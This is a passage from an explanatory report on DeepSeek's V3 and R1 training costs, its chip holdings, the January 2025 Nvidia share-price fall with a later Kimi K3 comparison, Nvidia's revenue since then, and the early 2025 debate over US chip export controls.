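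These calculations show only that the reported figures are consistent with each other, which doesn't prove they are true. Anyone can confirm V3's size from the published weights, but nobody outside DeepSeek can count the tokens it trained on. If the actual token count and chip hours were both twice what DeepSeek reported, the calculated chip speed would be the same.

To avoid relying on DeepSeek's token count, Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, estimated it from a standard rule that a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion for V3. He then calculated that training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figures. His cost estimate was only $2.9 million, mainly because he priced a chip at $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour.

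The match is partly luck, because two of Press's choices push the result in opposite directions. He counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, where the usual convention counts two, and he assumes that DeepSeek trained mostly on much longer passages than it did. Developers also depart from the 20-token rule, as Meta did when it used more than 38 tokens per parameter for its largest model. Still, DeepSeek would have needed to hide a great deal of data to change the result much, and neither Press nor Epoch AI found a reason to think that it had.

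### The same sum for Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison because Meta published both its training compute and its chip time. Training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, according to Willison, 30.84 million GPU-hours.

| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million (pre-training) | 30.84 million |
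| Operations per chip per second | 343 trillion | 342 trillion |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.3 million | $61.7 million |

DeepSeek and Meta got almost exactly the same amount of arithmetic out of each hour of chip time. V3 was cheaper than Llama mainly because its mixture of experts needed less arithmetic. Experts spread across many chips have to exchange far more data than the parts of a dense model, and DeepSeek's 8-bit numbers and communication schedule probably kept this from making V3 run more slowly than Llama.

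Meta could also have used a mixture of experts, but it chose a dense design to make training more stable. Hardware faults were frequent on its cluster of up to 16,384 H100s, and training stopped unexpectedly 419 times during one 54-day period. So part of the elevenfold difference comes from a cautious design choice by a company with plenty of chips.

### The $294,000 figure for R1

DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training cost when it released the model in January 2025. It published a figure eight months later, with the version of the paper in Nature. The figure assumes the same rental price of $2 an hour, and the revised *DeepSeek-R1* breaks it down.

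| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

A Reuters report carried by CTV News described R1 as a model that cost $294,000 and trained for 80 hours on 512 chips. Those 80 hours account for only $82,000 of that total. R1-Zero, which supplied some of R1's first training examples, ran for 198 hours on the same number of chips and accounted for more than two-thirds of the cost.

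The $294,000 excludes the cost of V3-Base, the model DeepSeek started from. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Training from scratch would also require V3's pre-training and context extension, for a total of about $5.9 million. That total still excludes the team's trial runs, such as its tests on a 30-billion-parameter model.

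The 101,000 GPU-hours are easily enough for R1-Zero's training. The model produced about 5.3 million answers during training, which allows 69 seconds of one chip's time per answer. If an answer averaged 9,000 tokens, generating it and learning from it would take around 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, or less than three seconds on one chip at full 16-bit speed. Chips are far less efficient at generating text than at pre-training, because they have to produce one token after another, so a wide margin is to be expected.

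In January, analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that DeepSeek had deliberately left R1's computing out of its paper because including it would have revealed more chips than the company's public story suggested. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that month that R1 was very cheap to make once V3 existed. If the figures DeepSeek later disclosed are right, Amodei's guess was the better one, because R1 took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as V3.

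The Nature paper's supplement also disclosed that DeepSeek had used A100 chips to prepare for R1, in the experiments with the 30-billion-parameter model. Reuters reported that this was the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s, but the company's engineers had written about them a year earlier. Their paper *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) described in detail a cluster of 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's owners had built in 2021, before the chip controls.

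### Experiments, staff and spare chips

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the American institute Ai2, estimated in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that pre-training experiments for V3 used two to four times as much computing as the official run. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would add $11 million to $22 million to the reported cost. He based the range on common practice, in which laboratories try out ideas on many small models before they train a large one. His own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to find the method for Tülu 3, and a published cost for that model would cover only the last of them.

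Lambert thought DeepSeek's annual spending was closer to $500 million. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, whose pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. Electricity for a cluster of more than 10,000 chips costs about the same. Most of his estimate is the cost of the chips, so the total depends on how many DeepSeek had.

The most widely cited estimate of DeepSeek's hardware costs comes from SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and its two slower versions for China, the H800 and H20. They estimated the total cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them over four years at $944 million.

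heise's *DeepSeek*, an article from a German technology publisher, lists the chips behind that estimate as 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s. Dividing $1.6 billion by these 60,000 chips gives about $27,000 for each chip and its share of a server, which is a believable price. The counts themselves are harder to assess. They draw on SemiAnalysis's proprietary model of the chip industry, and Patel and colleagues introduce them with "we believe". They also mention that DeepSeek had many H20s on order, so some of the 50,000 may not have arrived by the time it trained V3.

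This estimate covers much more than V3. DeepSeek shared the chips with its owner, High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading, serving customers and research. Attributing all $1.6 billion to one model would be as misleading as treating $5.576 million as the full cost. 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's official run used less than 1 percent of that.

### Disagreement over which chips

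Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, claimed on CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. American rules had barred H100s from China since before Nvidia began selling them, so the claim implied smuggling on a huge scale. heise suggests that Wang had confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation of chips. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in writing. Patel and colleagues also stressed that their figure of 50,000 chips was "not the same as 50,000 H100".

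Other accounts give different chip counts. Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, a Stanford University article, that DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and 50,000 H800s. He prices the H800s at $50 million, or $1,000 each, a small fraction of what such chips cost, so this part of his account is not reliable. Lambert cites a range of 20,000 to 50,000 "A100 equivalents", a unit that counts each faster chip as more than one A100. Since an H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as an A100, even the top of that range is equivalent to far fewer than 50,000 H100s.

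| Account | A100 | H800 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own papers | 10,000 | at least 2,048 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, as listed by heise | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Mok | 10,000 | 50,000 | – | – |
| Wang's claim | – | – | 50,000 | – |

A dash means the account gives no figure. All the accounts that mention A100s agree on the number, because DeepSeek had publicly described that cluster.

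The 10,000 H100s, which heise describes as grey-market purchases, are the most disputed part of SemiAnalysis's estimate. In June 2025, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published evidence, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in the answer. DeepSeek's "access" could also include H100s rented in data centres abroad, which the 2023 rule did not prohibit.

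Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek wrote that the network they designed for V3 could connect up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" meant they installed just over 2,000 H800s. This is hard to reconcile with a single cluster of 50,000 H800s. It fits better with SemiAnalysis's smaller number, especially if the remaining chips were elsewhere or busy with other work. Lambert likewise suspected that the 2,048 chips were DeepSeek's best cluster for pre-training and that the others were scattered or poorly connected.

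The chip controls therefore limited the hardware DeepSeek could assemble for one training run, but the company still had far more computing power than one would infer from the V3 report alone. Of the four accounts, SemiAnalysis's estimate of a mix of chips is the most plausible for early 2025, though its total could easily be wrong by tens of thousands of chips.

### Was V3 cheaper than the trend predicted?

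Training costs had been falling for years before V3, so a low price alone does not make it a breakthrough. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued in late January 2025 that V3 was about as cheap as one should have expected. He accepted the figure of roughly $6 million for the sake of argument and compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train.

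He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year, so a model trained a year after Sonnet should cost a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be about two times worse than the leading American models, meaning that it performed like a model trained with half as much effective compute. Combining the two estimates, he concluded that a cost eight times lower would be "totally normal" and that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

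The calculation is sensitive to its inputs, which can be written as

expected cost ratio = 4ᵗ × q

where t is the time between the two models in years and q is the allowance for V3's lower quality. With t = 1 and q = 2, the ratio is 8, and V3 is on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. But Amodei himself described V3 as close to American models that were seven to ten months older. With those values of t, the ratio is between 4.5 and 6.3, and V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than $25 million to $35 million. "A few $10M's" could be on either side of that line, and Amodei declined to give the exact number.

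The allowance for quality, q, matters even more. V3 trailed Sonnet at fixing real software and in science, but led it in mathematics. If the two models are considered equally good, q is 1, and V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $18 million to train, which it almost certainly did. Amodei put more weight on coding and on Anthropic's internal tests, which outsiders cannot check.

Amodei also had a stake in the answer. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek for customers, and its investors would have been uneasy at the idea that a rival could match its models for almost nothing. He was also campaigning for stricter chip controls. But he praised V3's engineering and called V3 "the real innovation" of the two models. He thought the important new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

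Several people who were not selling a model were more surprised. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, as saying that models this good were supposed to need clusters of about 16,000 chips. Lambert called many of the details in DeepSeek's report "shocking and extremely unexpected", and said its numbers made Meta look wasteful. The published record supports their surprise. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3. If costs fell fourfold a year, they would have fallen by a factor of 1.8 in that time, but V3 took less than a tenth of the compute and mostly scored higher.

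The two sides were using different baselines. V3 was far more efficient than the best open-weight model before it, whose makers had chosen a simpler design. It is unclear whether V3 was more efficient than the closed American models, because their developers do not publish their methods or costs. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had already been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, but that DeepSeek's compressed attention was new to many of them. They considered DeepSeek the first to reach this combination of cost and capability, and expected costs to fall another fivefold by the end of 2025.

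V3 probably beat the trend by a modest factor. A four- to tenfold fall in cost relative to Sonnet is impressive for under a year, but far smaller than the hundredfold or thousandfold gap many people inferred.

### Run with run, company with company

That larger gap came from comparing the cost of V3's final training run with the total budgets of American companies. Mok calls the comparison neither fair nor direct, since the American figures include data centres that will train many models and serve customers for years. Like-for-like comparisons give much smaller ratios.

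| What is compared | DeepSeek | American counterpart | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs at $2 an hour | V3: $5.6 million | Llama 3.1 405B: $62 million | 11 |
| Final runs as their developers described them | V3: $5.6 million | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: perhaps $20–50 million | 4–9 |
| Chips | about 50,000 Hoppers | xAI's Colossus cluster: two to three times as many | 2–3 |
| Annual spending | about $500 million | largest technology companies: about $10 billion | 20 |
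| One run against a company's annual budget | $5.6 million | about $10 billion | 1,800 |

The first two rows compare one training run with another and measure engineering efficiency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training his company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That figure is not comparable with those rows because it describes an older generation of models and may cover more than a final run.

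The next two rows compare the companies' resources, about which the experts disagree. Amodei used chip counts to argue that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI laboratories. Lambert compared annual budgets and found DeepSeek far behind the largest technology companies, which also spend on much besides language models. Counting chips overstates DeepSeek's training capacity, because more than half of its reported Hoppers were H20s, which are much slower at training than H100s.

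The right comparison also depends on whether a company is inventing V3's methods or reusing them. Inventing them would have required something like DeepSeek's whole organisation, at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A competent laboratory that read the published papers could skip many of the failed experiments and spend closer to the cost of the final run, but it would still have to assemble its own training data and write much of its own code. Lambert expected it to be a few years before an outsider could train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million.

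## The share-price fall of January 2025 and later demand for chips

### From release to sell-off

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, and American investors at first kept buying AI shares. Those shares rose sharply on Wednesday, after President Trump announced Stargate, a private venture that he said would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. The mood changed over the weekend. More than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app in those two days, according to Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI. By Monday 27 January the app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store.

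That day Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 percent, from $142.62 to $118.42. The Reuters report *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) put the loss of market value at $593 billion, and a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore put it at $589 billion. Either figure was more than twice the previous one-day record for an American company, the $279 billion that Nvidia lost in September 2024.

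Shares in other companies that expected to profit from building data centres also fell. The chip designer Marvell lost 19 percent and its rival Broadcom 17 percent. Vertiv, which builds data-centre infrastructure, lost 30 percent, and the power company Vistra, whose shares had risen on hopes of selling electricity to data centres, lost 28 percent. Oracle, one of Stargate's backers, lost 14 percent.

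### From cheap training to fewer chips

Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek's reported training cost was right, other developers could adopt the same methods and would need fewer chips for each model. Technology companies would then cut their plans for data centres, and Nvidia would sell too little to justify its share price.

On 24 January the blogger Jeffrey Emanuel published a 12,000-word essay that made the case for betting against Nvidia and circulated that weekend. DeepSeek was one of several reasons he gave. The Felder Report, an investment newsletter, quotes his claim that DeepSeek had matched other models at about 1/45th of the compute cost, which "suggests the entire industry has been massively over-provisioning compute resources". The 45-fold gap he claimed is about four times the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours between V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

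Nvidia's price was also unusually sensitive to doubts about growth. The shares had risen 239 percent in 2023 and 171 percent in 2024, and even after the fall they cost 56 times the company's annual earnings per share. At such a price, investors are paying mostly for profits they expect many years later. In the simplest textbook model, a company pays out all its profits, which grow at a rate g for ever, and investors require a return r:

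price / next year's profit = 1 / (r − g)

If investors require a return of 10 percent a year and expect profit to grow by 8 percent a year forever, the shares are worth 50 times next year's profit. If they lower the expected growth rate to 7.6 percent, the shares are worth about 42 times next year's profit, a fall of 17 percent. These growth rates are invented, and no company grows at 8 percent forever, but the example shows that the share price can fall this much without anyone expecting lower sales next year.

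Investors had weak grounds for inferring that if each model needed fewer chips, the industry would need fewer in total. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor, quoted in NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* (2025), reported "fears of peak spending on GPUs" among investors but thought progress in AI was more likely to increase the industry's demand for compute. They recommended buying Nvidia. A portfolio manager at Synovus, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, also called the fall an overreaction, but he gave a poor reason. He told Reuters that DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs, not data centres, although the full R1 needed data-centre hardware.

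### Whether DeepSeek caused the fall

Lee doubted that DeepSeek caused the fall. The company had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so he saw no obvious reason why its success should hurt Nvidia. He also found it hard to explain why Wall Street would take a week to react to R1. The delay is even harder to explain given that DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month before the fall. Lee suspected that someone had tipped off traders about Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. Trump announced the plan later that Monday. TSMC's shares had fallen 12 percent, and neither they nor Nvidia's dropped again after the announcement, which suggested to Lee that prices already reflected the news. He acknowledged that he could not prove this.

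DeepSeek explains the pattern of losses better than the prospect of a tariff on Taiwanese chips. AMD, a rival chip designer that also relies on TSMC, fell only 6 percent, and a tariff would hardly hurt Vistra, an American power company, more than Nvidia. Fear that the industry would build fewer data centres explains both companies' losses. Companies that stood to gain from cheaper AI also did comparatively well. Yue Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2 percent relative to firms with low exposure around DeepSeek's release. The gain was larger among firms that were short of money, which benefit most from a free model.

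A plausible explanation for the delay is that few investors read technical reports, whereas the app's ranking was easy to understand. Emanuel's essay had only 35 readers the day after he posted it, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, a summary of a MarketWatch article. Then two well-known technology investors shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers on X. Semafor's *The real DeepSeek revelation* describes how predictions of ruin for American AI companies spread on social media all weekend, while the stock market was closed. DeepSeek was therefore probably the main cause of the fall, although the change between Friday and Monday was in how many investors had heard of it.

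### The release of Kimi K3

Another fall in share prices coincided with the release of Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared the two episodes. He used market commentary to choose a window of days for each release, then measured how much prices changed between the close on the first day and the close on the last. The table shows some of his results, in percent.

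| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Tencent | +1.4 | −1.3 |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1 |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1 |

The broad American indices fell by almost the same amount in January 2025 and July 2026. The heaviest losses in January 2025 were among chipmakers and other suppliers of computing, while in July 2026 they were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI laboratories that compete with Moonshot.

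Taboga explains the difference by price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported a very low training cost. Investors took this as news about how much computing AI requires, which matters most to companies that sell computing. Moonshot charged $15 for K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 uses a lot of tokens, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 percent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers gained another supplier at roughly the existing price, but investors had little reason to think that AI needed fewer chips than they had assumed.

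A new competitor does the most harm to companies that have little to sell except their models. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index, and MiniMax had the only open model that accepted images and video directly. K3 threatened both positions. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open-weight models, barely moved. Those companies have large businesses in cloud computing, shopping or games and can profit from a good model whoever makes it.

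The explanation is reasonable, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears in the table. Taboga has no January 2025 figures for Zhipu or MiniMax, so he cannot show that shares in such laboratories would not have fallen when DeepSeek released R1. His first window also covers one trading day and his second two, measured from close to close.

He also warns that both periods included other news, such as company earnings reports. In July 2026, investors were already revaluing chip companies, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Economists would normally try to remove such influences, for example by subtracting the return that each share usually earns when the whole market moves, but Taboga does not. He adds that the releases could have lowered prices by more than the observed declines, since good news on the same days could have offset part of their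 effect. Nvidia's 4.6 percent loss in July might have had little to do with K3. Its 17 percent loss in January 2025 is easier to attribute to DeepSeek, because it was so large and came on a single day when the company dominated the news.

### Nvidia's sales since the fall

The Nasdaq 100 made up its losses within days, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak-out*, and a year later Nvidia's shares were 60 percent above their level after the fall. Nvidia's sales are a more direct test of investors' fears than its share price. The table shows its revenue in billions of dollars for selected quarters.

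| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 35 | 31 |
| April 2025 | 44 | – |
| July 2025 | 47 | 41 |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 51.2 |
| April 2026 | 82 | – |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 89.0 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 |

The April figures come from Taboga. The October 2024 and July 2025 figures follow from growth rates that Nvidia published in November 2025 and August 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

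Two years after the last full quarter before V3's release, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was three and a half times as high. Total revenue growth also sped up, from 62 percent in the year to October 2025 to 103 percent in the following year, as Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026. The companies that run the largest data centres accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest data-centre revenue, according to a filing summarised in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI cloud providers and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, so demand had spread well beyond the technology giants.

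Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing to China. Because that quarter has an extra week, revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of demand because it depends on prices as well as the number of chips sold. Some of it may come from customers financed by the industry itself. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide Nearly 3% as AI Circular Financing Worries Deepen* (2026) reported growing concern among investors about such arrangements, in which a supplier's money comes back to it as orders. In November 2026 the press reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* said the inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges.

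Nvidia's share price is a worse guide to chip demand than its revenue. According to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), the shares closed at $125.53 on 20 November 2026, after reports of an SEC inquiry. That was only 6 percent above their price after the DeepSeek sell-off, although quarterly revenue had more than doubled since the sell-off.

### Cheaper use and total use

Lee had predicted that chip demand would keep growing, whatever the reason for the fall in share prices. He pointed out that the price of computing had dropped for 60 years, and that companies such as Intel and Nvidia grew rapidly in that time because people found many more uses for computing. Economists call an extreme case of this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal.

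Whether efficiency raises or lowers total consumption depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price. Suppose new methods cut the computing needed per token by a factor of k, the price falls by the same factor, and use grows by a factor of kᵉ. The exponent e is the elasticity of demand. Total computing then changes by a factor of

kᵉ / k = kᵉ⁻¹

If the cost per token falls tenfold and e is 0.5, people use about three times as many tokens and total computing falls by two-thirds. If e is 1.5, they use about 32 times as many tokens and total computing more than triples. The investors who sold Nvidia implicitly assumed a low e, while Lee expected a high one.

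The effect of better methods on demand for chips also matters for chip controls. If developers come to want fewer chips, a country that cannot buy the best ones loses less each year. If they want more, chips remain scarce and withholding them still sets a rival back somewhat.

Taboga considers Nvidia's growth an example of the Jevons paradox. He also estimates AI use from traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Its traffic rose about 110-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, and use of the leading American laboratories' closed models grew nearly fortyfold. But OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and some of its growth may have come from customers who previously bought directly from a laboratory. A token can also need far more computing on one model than on another, so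 computing may not have grown at the same rate as tokens.

The increase also had causes other than lower prices. Customers were moving to reasoning models and to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and both use far more tokens per task. People would have wanted some of these abilities even at the old prices. Laboratories were also starting to spend much more on reinforcement learning. In January 2025 Amodei said at Davos that this stage had so far used very little computing and might eventually use more than pre-training. DeepSeek encouraged this shift by publishing its method, but OpenAI had already begun it with o1.

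Nvidia's revenue therefore disproves the prediction that spending on AI chips had peaked in January 2025, but it does not show that DeepSeek increased that spending. Nvidia was growing fast before V3, and Trump announced Stargate before most investors had heard of R1. Demand might have grown just as much without DeepSeek, or even more, if companies that copied its methods bought fewer chips than they otherwise would have. Settling the question would require an estimate of how much use rises when prices fall and models stay the same, but prices and models changed together between 2025 and 2026.

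## The first calls to tighten or drop chip controls, January to May 2025

Investors argued about whether cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, and people in Washington about whether it made restricting them pointless. Within ten days of the sell-off, experts had cited V3 and R1 as reasons to tighten America's chip controls, rely on them less, or redesign them.

### Amodei's case for tighter controls

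Amodei published the best-known case for tightening chip controls on 29 January. He saw V3 as a normal step in the long decline in training costs. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend as much as before, or more, because better models are so valuable. He therefore expected American and Chinese laboratories to use DeepSeek's methods in training runs that cost billions of dollars.

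He predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have enough chips. If China also had enough, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they could use it to build better models. In his view, only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, so greater efficiency was no reason to lift them.

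Amodei thought R1 had matched OpenAI's o1 because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new. Raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could build a good reasoning model. He expected this to end as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Amodei also argued that smuggling could not supply chips on the scale that mattered. He thought smugglers could hide the roughly $1 billion that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips cost, but that $10 billion would be hard to conceal. Reporting on the trade is consistent with this. Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) cites journalists who interviewed eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of sales worth more than $100 million. At the $20,000 per chip implied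 by Amodei's figures, their combined sales of at least $800 million would cover about 40,000 chips, while a million chips would cost $20 billion.

Nvidia's later sales support Amodei's claim that companies reinvest what they save. His argument that more chips would lead to lasting dominance is weaker, because a rival that copies or steals a finished model gets much of its capability without the chips used to train it, though it still needs chips to run the model for many users. A short lead would last only if AI sped up its own development faster than others could copy it, and Amodei presented this only as a possibility.

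### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared on the same day and drew the opposite conclusion. Brookings argued that a laboratory with plenty of chips has little reason to use them carefully, whereas Chinese engineers had fewer and so found methods that their American counterparts had neglected. China would eventually make leading chips too, and would then have both the hardware and the better methods. Brookings recommended that the United States invest at home and keep AI regulation light, because trying to hinder a rival could backfire.

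Some evidence supports this. In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese outlet, published in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability from "limited resources". V3's engineering also suits the H800's slower links. In Sheehan and Winter-Levy's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called DeepSeek's efficiency a likely "knock-on effect" of the controls.

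But the controls applied to every Chinese laboratory, and most of them copied the design of Meta's Llama, according to Liang's interviewer. Scarcity alone cannot explain what DeepSeek did. Allen points to the company's origins in high-speed trading, where firms compete to make their computers faster by billionths of a second. High-Flyer was working on efficient computing before the United States restricted any AI chips. Mixture of experts, which accounts for most of V3's saving over Llama, also predates the controls.

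RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, adds that American laboratories constantly look for savings too, and that a shortage of chips limits the experiments researchers use to find them. If scarcity led to better research, the poorest start-ups would lead the field. DeepSeek's compressed attention illustrates the need for experiments. Liang said that it began as one young researcher's idea and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

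Liang wanted more chips. When the interviewer asked about fundraising, he said that money had "never been the problem for us" and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said this six months before R1, so he was not responding to the American debate. The remark is good evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, but it does not rule out the Brookings argument, because DeepSeek could have resented the shortage and still learned from it.

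Allen also reports that Liang said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing for the same result. In the interview ChinaTalk translated, Liang gave similar numbers but a different cause. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed twice as much computing because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Better methods could close both gaps and would have been worth finding however many chips DeepSeek had.

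In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which covers competition with the Chinese Communist Party, offered another explanation. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train efficiently on H800s. He cited Nvidia records that credit an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and give V3's total as 2.788 million GPU-hours. Both passages closely match DeepSeek's V3 report, so the records may partly summarise it. Nvidia may well have helped an important customer, but these quotations do not show how much.

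Limited access to hardware probably influenced some of DeepSeek's work, especially on communication between chips. The evidence does not support the broader claim that the controls made Chinese AI better than it would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's best hardware.

### What training on H800s proved

Lin and Heim argued that DeepSeek's success exposed faults in the design of the controls. They said the US government had left the H800 on sale, written its rules so slowly that buyers had time to stockpile, and failed to notice that TSMC was making chips for Huawei.

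Allen explains how the H800 gap arose. Nvidia puts tiny electrical fuses in its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses to slow the A100's links to other chips, which created the A800 without a new design. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Officials had expected any such product to take years and had assumed that Chinese buyers would have to use the V100, a chip from 2017, in the meantime. Former officials told Allen that the government understood its mistake by December 2022, but BIS did not correct it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to 31 October 2023, including some chips that were of little use for AI.

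Because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China for months, V3 is weak evidence of how a well-designed control would perform. Sam Winter-Levy, Sheehan's co-author, made a similar argument. He thought the controls had begun to have a real effect only in October 2023, and that a gap could reopen as American companies installed newer chips that China could not buy. He thought DeepSeek had made it less realistic to hope to prevent China from training any highly capable model, but that the controls could still realistically serve the more modest aim of slowing the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and armed forces, because serving billions of people takes far more computing than training one model.

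Problems with DeepSeek's service offered some support for this. As its app became popular, DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing power was a far more likely cause.

It is harder to say what would have happened if BIS had barred the H800 from the start. RAND suggests that DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which calculate 6.7 times more slowly than H100s. If calculation speed were the only limit, V3's 54 days of pre-training would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s, or the same 54 days on about 13,700. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to 30,000 H20s by early 2025.

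DeepSeek could also have used the 10,000 A100s that its owner bought before the controls. They can do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 3,000 H800s, more than DeepSeek used for V3. The A100s lack the H800's fast 8-bit mode and their cluster had slower links, so training would have been harder but probably still possible. A better rule in 2022 would probably have delayed a model like V3 without preventing it.

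The argument that controls act with a delay also has a weakness, because supporters can always say the main effect is still to come. Allen predicted that China would suffer most over the next tenfold, hundredfold and thousandfold increases in computing, a prediction nobody could test in early 2025.

### Algorithms that need large amounts of computing

Another way to judge the controls is by how much progress a laboratory can make without more chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements in language models into compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help a great deal in large models but bring little benefit, or even do harm, in small ones.

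They measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = computing the old method needs / computing the new method needs

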